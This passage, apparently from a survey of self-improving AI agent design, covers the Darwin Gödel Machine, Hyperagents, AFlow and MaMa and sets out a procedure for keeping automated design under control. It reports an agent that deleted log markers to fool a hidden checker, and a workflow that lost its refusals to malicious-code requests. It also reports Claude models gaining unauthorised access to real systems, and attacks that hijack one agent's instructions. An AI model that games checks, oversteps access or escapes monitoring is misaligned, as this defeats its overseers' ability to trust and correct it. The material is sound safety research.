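The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. With the same model, the agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% on Polyglot, barely above the starting agent's 35.6%.

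### Editing the procedure for improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself. Getting better at reviewing papers doesn't give an agent this advantage. The step that proposes improvements is also fixed, and its instructions are about coding.

*Hyperagents* therefore lets its meta-agent change any part of the program it shares with the task-solving agent. The first meta-agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. In the main experiment, the program learned two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot.

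1. The outer loop picks a parent in much the same way as before, using its average score on both jobs.
2. The parent's meta-agent reads earlier versions and their results, then edits the program, including its own code if it chooses.
3. The new version judges 10 papers and writes three reward functions. If it succeeds at least once on each job, it goes on to 100 papers and six reward functions in total.
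4. If the new version runs, it joins the archive. When the loop later picks it as a parent, its edited meta-agent makes the next change.

In some runs, the agents began keeping a file of lessons from earlier versions, though nobody had asked them to. In one run, version 55 predicted 63% of accept-or-reject decisions correctly but rejected too many good papers. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%. The meta-agent recorded that an earlier edit had overcorrected and rewrote the reviewing prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

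The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on held-out tests.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta-agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

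The starting agent's score of zero is misleading because the agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The fixed meta-agent is also a weak baseline, since it worked from a one-line instruction. The hand-adapted system is a fairer comparison, and Hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. Self-editing seems to have replaced the human work of adapting the designer to each job, which is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it produced a better designer than people could.

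### One harness for solving and redesigning

Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, gets large gains even though its designer never edits itself. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. On text classification, Meta-Harness matched the best earlier automatic methods with a tenth as many tests. On 200 olympiad-level maths problems, one harness for retrieving worked examples raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

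Results varied by subject. Compared with the hand-designed harness that did best overall, accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on predicting criminal charges but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry task. Lee and colleagues expect their method to improve as coding agents do, but the improvements in coding agents would come from outside the loop.

Xu removes the separate designer. The starting harness is a 49-line Python file with a short prompt, a tool for shell commands and a simple loop. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, running on the same harness, then reads the full records of those attempts and rewrites the harness. It can add at most 500 lines in the first round and 100 in the last, and it leaves notes for the next round. An edit that helps the agent handle long records should therefore also help with the next redesign.

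The table gives average scores on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. The engineered harness is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Engineered harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

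Three of the four models roughly matched a professionally built harness after five rounds. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, however, came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. On five further benchmarks, its average score rose by 12.5 points, mostly because the new harness shortened search results that had exceeded the model's input limit. That fix raised its score on one benchmark from 34% to 90%. Its scores on the other four rose by only 1.6 points on average, which could be chance.

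GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness worse. In the first round it added a feature that deleted old parts of a long conversation, sometimes including the user's requests. Runs got longer because the agent had lost information it needed. Luna wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition, and over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 to 48,000 characters. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% at the start to 31% by the end.

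Xu placed several safeguards where the agent couldn't edit them:

- the software that calls the model, runs commands and records everything
- a check that rejects edits to anything except the harness
- isolated environments for running code
- limits on internet access during redesign
- a scan of the test runs for cheating

The acceptance check also confirms that a new version can complete a task with a simulated model, but it doesn't compare the new version's score with the old one's, so Luna's changes passed. A check like AutoDesign's, which rejects a harness if its development score falls, might have stopped the decline.

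### Does each round make the next one better?

Rising scores don't establish that improvement compounds, because a fixed designer can also raise scores for a while. Compounding requires the designer itself to improve. Suppose that the first round of self-editing adds g to some measure of design skill, and that each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

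```
g · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),   for r ≠ 1
```

A system can improve its own ability to improve and still level off. Suppose the first round of changes produces a gain of g, and each later round produces r times the gain of the one before. If r = 0.8, the total gain never exceeds 5g. If r = 1, each round adds the same amount. The gains grow from round to round only if r is above 1, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

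A direct test would give several successive designers the same starting agent, budget and unfamiliar tasks. *Hyperagents* comes closest to this. It froze meta-agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design, then gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for olympiad maths solutions.

| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task-solving agent only | 0.100 |
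| The meta-agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the meta-agents had learned something general about improving agents. But it compares only a first designer with a later one, so it can't show whether successive gains were growing or shrinking. A large early gain was also easier because the starting grader scored zero due to its output format.

In a second experiment, self-editing continued for 200 rounds. Programs that started with the transferred agents reached 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the earlier improvements did not compound strongly, since the head start should then have produced a clear lead. Progress in the project's experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which the researchers suggest may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed.

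They also let the agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average score on the two original jobs was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the agent could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. In every run, the agent reinvented a well-known way of balancing strong candidates against neglected ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a gain from making this rule editable.

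Xu's experiment doesn't test compounding directly either, because it has no version in which the redesigning agent keeps the original harness. The improved harness may have helped with later redesigns, but the same model might have done as well with the original harness.

#### Solving tasks and improving harnesses are different skills

People who argue that gains will compound usually assume that a better problem-solver is also a better designer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by separating the model that updates a harness from the model that uses it. They compared seven models as updaters on three benchmarks.

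The best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. On a set of tasks that depend on written procedures, updates by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one data-processing task, both models wrote nearly the same procedure, and each version fixed the same omission.

The benefit varied much more with the model using the harness. On software repair, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Opus 4.6. Weak models often failed to load the new instructions or stopped following them partway through a task. Strong models had less room to improve. If this pattern holds more widely, a self-editing agent may gain less from each harness update as it gets stronger, which would push r below 1.

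Xu's results seem to contradict this, since the stronger model in each family improved its harness more. Ursekar and colleagues also found large differences between designers in HarnessOpt-Bench. The scope of the edits probably explains much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues allowed changes to written procedures, prompts and memories but kept the tools and control code fixed. Xu's agents could rewrite everything, so they had more ways to cause damage. Lin and colleagues also averaged scores over all tasks, including the early ones attempted before most updates, which would make the updaters look more alike.

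#### Limits of a fixed model

Changing the harness can't make up for everything a model lacks. Hebbar and colleagues raised accuracy on 191 categories of Chinese criminal charges from 13.5% to 50.0% by updating the harness, but then progress stalled. Training the model raised accuracy to 70.1%. However, they describe running the training attempts against the test questions, so 70.1% is not a held-out result and probably overstates what training added.

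*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a way to examine this limit. The method runs the same model many times with its original harness and with one optimised by Meta-Harness, then compares pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the new harness leads on single attempts but the lead disappears over many, it has mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve, and these gains run out once the model solves all of those tasks reliably. If the lead remains over many attempts, the harness may have let the model solve new tasks.

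### Why review gets harder at each level

A reviewer can judge a target system by reading its code and testing it on the kind of task it will do. A change to the designer is harder to judge because it affects every system the designer will build later, and none of those exist yet. A change to the procedure for improving designers affects those systems even less directly, through the designers it produces. In Hyperagents, for example, a wrong diagnosis in the lessons file could misdirect many later edits, even though the file looks like harmless record-keeping.

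Approving one version also gives little assurance about the next. After its first five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness went through two more on a new benchmark, and its score on tasks involving images rose by 10.4 points. But the last edit added a rule that made one category of older tasks impossible, and the score on the older benchmark fell from 47 to 38. Even a thorough review of the fifth version could not have found this problem, because the rule didn't exist yet. Xu had included 20 older tasks in the last round to catch this kind of damage, but none belonged to the affected category.

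Small risks also add up over a long series of edits. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and later edits never removed one, a system would have only a 45% chance of being free of such faults after 80 edits. Real edits aren't independent, and testing catches some faults, but approving only the first few versions would not be enough. The *Hyperagents* paper warns that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them.

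Keeping the evaluator fixed helps only if the agent can't tamper with the evidence the evaluator uses. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a model from pretending to use tools. The agent's code added markers to the log when the model really used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for copies of those markers in the model's own text. After two edits, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The checker then had nothing to find, though the model could still pretend. Another version, which addressed the problem more honestly, scored 1.67 out of 2.

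*Hyperagents* suggests eventually letting agents modify the evaluation process as well. A higher score could then mean only that the test had become easier, so reviewers would need a separate, fixed test to compare versions.

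## Keeping automated design under control

A team of agents may replace a design many times after a person has approved it, so control has to cover the design process as well as the first result. People control such a team if they can tell what it has built, limit what the built system may do, stop it, and trust that those limits will still hold after the next redesign.

A developer can check all of this. To check that they know what the team built, they pick any running system and look up its version, agents, models, tools and permissions, and who approved them. To test the limits, they have the system attempt forbidden actions in a safe environment and see whether anything blocks them. They repeat this test on every new version to find out whether the limits survive redesign. To test whether they can stop everything, they run a shutdown drill, which has to include finished target systems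 because these can keep running after the designing team has stopped.

It's easy to skip these repeat tests, because a redesign can make a system less safe while its task scores rise.

### A workflow that stopped refusing

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with AFlow. The researchers started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and let AFlow improve the workflow for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems from HumanEval. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. They then gave the first and final workflows 160 requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark. The last column gives the results for the final workflow with a safety instruction added.

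| | Before AFlow | After AFlow | After AFlow, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Requests that got harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final workflow makes three independent attempts at the task, and an ensemble step picks one. Generators often produce this pattern, and nothing in it looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues trace the harm to how the ensemble step chooses. In their example, the request was for a program that sends spam from a network of hijacked computers. Two attempts only simulated contact with the network's control server, while the third contained code to contact it. The ensemble step picked the third because it followed the description most closely, which would be a sensible choice for an ordinary coding problem.

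The system also seems to have produced harmful code more often simply because it refused fewer requests. Before optimisation, it refused 58 requests and produced harmful code for 87 of the other 102, or 85%. Afterwards, it refused nine and produced harmful code for 133 of the other 151, or 88%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from fewer refusals, although the success rate doesn't measure whether the successful answers also became more harmful.

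Making three attempts can reduce refusals even if the ensemble step has no preference for harmful code. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time and its attempts are independent, all three will be refusals about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). An ensemble step that always picks an answer over a refusal would then leave a refusal rate close to the measured 5.6%. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request aren't independent and AFlow may also have changed the prompts.

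The added instruction told the ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions, and it restored 12 of the 49 lost refusals. The effect may be small partly because the step can't pick a safe answer when all three attempts are harmful. Shao and colleagues call the remedy "patch-style", because a person has to find the faulty step before adding the instruction, and nobody can easily predict which steps the next search will produce.

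The experiment covers one optimised workflow and one model from 2024, and the model complied with most of the harmful requests from the start. It also has no hand-built workflow for comparison. A person who built the same ensemble would probably have lost the refusals too, but might have thought to test for them, whereas AFlow had only the coding score to guide it.

### Designing against a hostile agent

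The obvious response is to include safety in the score that guides the search. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, ICML, 2026) does this by adding an adversary to an AFlow-style search. A meta-agent designs a system, and the adversary attacks it by taking over one of its agents and rewriting that agent's instructions. The adversary can't change the tools or the links between agents.

The meta-agent looks for the design a that maximises

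```
average of  q(a) + η · s(a′)
```

where a′ is the least safe system that the adversary can make from a by rewriting up to ε agents. The quality q measures how well the system works when nobody attacks it, and s measures its safety under attack. Judge models score both from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The weight η determines how much safety counts relative to quality. In the main experiments, η and ε are both 1.

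This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. Nobody can calculate the worst possible attack on a system of language models, so MaMa searches for it.

1. The meta-agent picks an earlier design from an archive, using AFlow's selection formula. It reads the five strongest attacks on that design, along with comments on its quality, and writes a modified version.
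2. The new system runs without an attack, and a judge scores its quality.
3. The adversary tries 25 attacks, learning from the strongest ones so far. The five that do the most damage determine the safety score.
4. The design enters the archive with its scores and attacks, and the loop repeats. The design with the highest combined score wins.

GPT-5.1 designed the systems and Llama 3.3 70B ran their agents. Qwen3-32B played the adversary, because other models have stronger safeguards against misuse and would have refused the role. The table shows average safety scores in four simulated jobs. The figures without an attack come from the five least safe of 25 runs, to make the comparison fair.

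| Job | Initial system, no attack | Initial system, under attack | MaMa design, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The initial systems already used two common defences, filtering the available tools and restricting each agent's access to them. But one hostile agent could still do serious damage, such as sending large sums of money to a bank account or deleting a user's files.

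The MaMa designs became safer mainly by adding agents that check the others. Many require three agents for a single action: one to give the instruction, one to draft the action and one to approve it. A hostile agent then has to deceive at least one other agent before it can do harm. Agents also watch for one another's mistakes and try to make amends, for example by apologising for spam that another agent has sent, though an apology helps less after a bank transfer. A reward that divides by cost, like the one in MAS², would penalise designs with these extra agents.

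The most convincing results come from a separate test in which the adversary had to make a particular agent take a particular action, and a fixed rule rather than a judge model determined whether it had succeeded. Attacks succeeded much less often against the MaMa design than against the two common defences, but they still worked 17.0% of the time on travel planning (compared with 56.5%) and 24.8% of the time on code generation (compared with 46.7%). For malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools, the success rate fell from 21.1% to 0.7% on travel planning but only from 10.3% to 9.7% on code generation.

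#### The price of preparing for more attackers

Nöther and colleagues also ran the search with two and three hostile agents. Average quality across the four jobs fell from 3.7 with one hostile agent to 3.3 with two and 2.9 with three. The personal assistant's quality fell most, from 3.4 to 1.5, which is near the bottom of the scale.

They describe the resulting systems as safer, but the average safety scores were 4.18, 4.25 and 4.05, with no clear trend. If each system faced as many attackers in the final test as it had during the search, a steady score would still be an achievement. Preparing for several attackers may often be unnecessary, since most systems designed against one hostile agent stayed safe with up to three. Safety fell steeply only beyond that, often when the adversary controlled more than half of the agents.

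#### What the safety score can miss

To check the judges, Nöther and colleagues compared their ratings with human ratings of 50 randomly chosen runs. Agreement was 0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. These scores are good, but 50 runs are too few to establish how a judge handles rare failures. Even if a judge made no serious mistakes in 50 runs, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 6%. The search also favours designs the judge rates highly, so it may favour any harmful behaviour the judge overlooks.

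Adding quality and safety scores together also lets high quality make up for poor safety. With η = 1, a design that scores 4.8 for quality and 2.5 for safety beats one that scores 3.6 for both, by 7.3 to 7.2. A developer who would never release a system with a safety score of 2.5 should reject such designs first and rank only the rest. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends building security checks into the selection of candidates, because an evaluator that rewards only finished tasks may keep selecting changes that violate permissions.

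In MaMa, the user is innocent and one agent is hostile, whereas in the AFlow experiment the agents did what a malicious user asked. A system that resists a hostile agent could still write malware on request, so it needs both kinds of test.

### An ordered procedure

The evidence supports eight steps, ordered so that each can rely on the earlier ones. For example, a test of forbidden actions needs a specification that lists them. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a single team of design agents.

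| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Approve the specification | Recommended |
| 2. Restrict the design space | Tested for producing designs that work, but not for preventing harm |
| 3. Check each design before it runs | Tested for structural faults only |
| 4. Enforce permissions outside the editable code | Tested; has blocked real attempts to break the rules |
| 5. Retest safety after every change | Tested during design, in MaMa; recommended after release |
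| 6. Log every version | Recommended, and in use |
| 7. Cap depth and spending | In common use, but its effect on safety is unclear |
| 8. Keep a way to roll back | Recommended, with little evidence on how well it works |

Many of the recommendations come from a checklist by Shao and colleagues, who describe its measures as necessary but not sufficient.

### Before the first run

The specification should cover the goal, the permitted tools and data, the forbidden actions, the budget and the tests. It could usefully include the three dimensions Gong and colleagues use to describe self-improving systems: how long a change lasts, what the system may change, and how much of the improvement loop runs without outside intervention. A team that redesigns one workflow for one question needs less supervision than a team that keeps its changes and chooses which to accept.

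Approval should apply to a particular version, because some builders, like the Confucius meta-agent, can change settings after the user's confirmation. Shao and colleagues call for human review in their checklist whenever an agent tries to change its basic goals or safety constraints. New permissions should also get human review, even when they help the system do its job. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that success on a task is evidence that a change is useful but doesn't authorise its wider use.

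Restricting the design space makes designs easier to inspect and may also keep designers away from unreliable arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, and experiments on swarms of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. A design space that permits only defined calls between agents would exclude these looser arrangements. But it wouldn't have prevented the loss of refusals in AFlow, which required only three attempts and a step that picks one of them.

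#### Checking the structure

*MermaidFlow* (2025) checks a workflow before running it. It represents the workflow as a graph in Mermaid, a simple language for drawing diagrams, and a program translates the graph into Python. Each node has an input type and an output type. A validator accepts the graph only if the types match, the roles are valid and all the parts connect. The graph can't contain cycles, which prevents endless loops in the graph but also useful ones, such as returning faulty code to the agent that wrote it.

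The search changes a workflow through a fixed set of edits, such as adding, replacing or deleting a node, and most of these edits have a condition. In a chain a → b → c, for example, the search may delete b only if

```
output type of a = input type of c
```

If every edit meets its condition, a valid workflow stays valid after any number of edits. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier methods and faster progress towards workflows that run.

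The subtitle calls this method "safety-constrained", but safety here means that the parts fit together. The AFlow workflow that stopped refusing could pass such a check, since three code writers can pass their output to a step that accepts code. A repair that bypasses a reviewer, like the one in MAS², could also pass, because if the reviewer receives a solution and returns a solution, the types still match without it.

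A developer could close this gap by giving reviewed work a type of its own:

```
programmer:  problem → draft
reviewer:    draft → reviewed solution
publisher:   reviewed solution → answer
```

Deleting the reviewer would then send a draft to a step that accepts only reviewed solutions, so the validator would reject the edit. This check guarantees that a reviewer runs, though not that it reviews well. It works only if the designers can't edit the type definitions or the validator.

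### Limits that the designers can't edit

A permission check in separate software stays in place whatever the designers write, while an instruction in a prompt is part of the design, so the next redesign may remove it. Separate checks are among the best-supported steps, because they stopped agents from breaking the rules in both EvoTrias and the Meta-Agent Challenge.

Agents' judgement is a poor substitute for such limits, especially when they import tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time. Even when told to check for safety first, it refused only 69.0% of the time. Tools that agents write themselves also need checking. Across eight models, agents created an insecure tool or used a sound one unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases.

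Anthropic has described how it applied outside limits to a very large team. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents the job of writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and no researcher directed them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, working within several layers of control:

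- Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.
- A gateway outside the sandboxes carried every request to the language model, the code repository and the shared database.
- A classifier checked each shell command and file edit before it ran.
- An offline monitor reviewed each of the team's actions.

This kind of gateway is also a natural place for an off switch. Every model call passes through it, so closing it would prevent all 1,000 agents from choosing another step.

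The run is encouraging evidence that a large team can do hard work under strict isolation. It is weaker evidence about automated design, because the agents wrote proofs rather than redesigning agents. The task also suited isolation unusually well, because the agents needed no information beyond what they received at the start and a computer could check every step of proofs written in the Lean language. A team that builds customer-service agents has no such exact test and may need access to real systems.

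Agents' need for access tends to loosen the limits on them over time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Better models and safeguards may make failures rarer, but wider access increases the damage each one could do. Somebody should therefore explicitly approve each increase in access.

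#### When the boundary itself fails

Outside limits work only if someone sets them up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an external partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

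Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Developers can rely less on a model's good behaviour if they test the sandbox's boundary from inside before the agents start. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address from each sandbox would probably have revealed this mistake.

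### Retesting after every change

One safety test before release isn't enough for a system that keeps changing. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered which actions had earned good ratings, and tested its safety every 10 rounds. Safety held steady through the test at round 50, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

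Changes to memory or the models can do as much damage as changes to the workflow. In another experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected written strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repair, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to 66.9%. One model's rate of safe answers also fell when it trained on problems it had written itself, although Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the data for a similar model. Extra safety training raised the safe-answer rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A designing team that fine-tunes models or keeps notes therefore needs safety tests for those changes too.

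An acceptance rule like AutoDesign's could include safety:

```
accept the new version only if
    quality(new) > quality(current)   and
    safety(new)  ≥ safety(approved) − m
```

Here m is a small allowance for random variation, and the approved version is the last one that a person reviewed. Comparing each new version's safety with that of the approved version prevents a slow decline. If the rule instead compared each version with the one before it, and m were two percentage points, 15 changes could each pass and together lower the refusal rate by 30 points, about as much as AFlow's workflow lost.

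The test also has to be large enough. With 160 requests and a refusal rate of 36%, chance typically moves the result by about four points, which could hide a three-point loss but not one as large as AFlow's. As with other scores, the designers shouldn't see the test cases.

Retesting each design as thoroughly as MaMa does, with 25 attacks, would add 500 runs to a search over 20 designs. It would take fewer runs to test every version on a small fixed set of harmful requests and forbidden actions, and save the full set of attacks for versions that are about to replace the one in use.

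### Logs, caps and a way back

A useful log entry identifies the parent version, the exact change, the models and permissions, the test results and who approved the change. The designers may need to read the log, but they shouldn't be able to alter it. Recording the parent version helps people investigate failures, but Gong and colleagues point out that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that they inherited the fault, since another shared cause could produce the same pattern.

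Keeping logs is easier than finding the right entry in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The AI-run search that selected those transcripts had missed some with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Much of this work might have been unnecessary if each run had been reliably labeled as having internet access or not.

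#### Caps on depth and spending

When agents can create other agents, a limit on each agent isn't enough. If every agent creates b others, and this continues for d levels below the first agent, the total number is

```
1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)
```

If each agent creates five others (b = 5), there are 156 agents after three levels and 781 after four, counting the first. A limit of $10 per agent would let those 781 agents spend $7,810 in total. All the agents should share one budget, and software outside their control should enforce it. A gateway that carries every model call can do this, since it can count the calls.

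Caps also help prevent failed runs and overcomplicated designs. Martin and colleagues first ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, but more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. They later gave each agent a separate virtual machine. In MaMa, a limit of 50 messages and tool calls per run discouraged the meta-agent from designing needlessly complicated systems.

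The depth limit should cover designers that build other designers, since review gets harder at each level. A cautious default would be to stop a target system from building further agents unless the specification allows it.

#### Rolling back

In a rollback, restoring an old version of the code is easier than undoing the effects a change has already had elsewhere. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission and stores it as a reusable skill. The skill earns high scores, later workflows use it, and a new model is trained on those workflows. Deleting the skill then leaves the workaround in the workflows and possibly in the model.

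A full rollback therefore has to find everything that descended from the faulty change, including memories, trained models and systems already in use. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that one successful attempt proves that an attack works, whereas proving a recovery means checking every place where the fault could become active again. In their survey, they found plenty of research on blocking and containing unsafe changes, but little on repairing what descended from them or on testing whether the fault returns once the system starts adapting again.

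Developers can rehearse a rollback by planting a harmless marker in a test version, letting the team of agents build on it for several rounds, then rolling back and searching for the marker in everything that remains. They should continue the rehearsal for a few more rounds of design, in case the marker returns from a memory file or a trained model. But a rollback can't recall a payment or an email, so the checklist by Shao and colleagues requires a person's approval before high-stakes actions.
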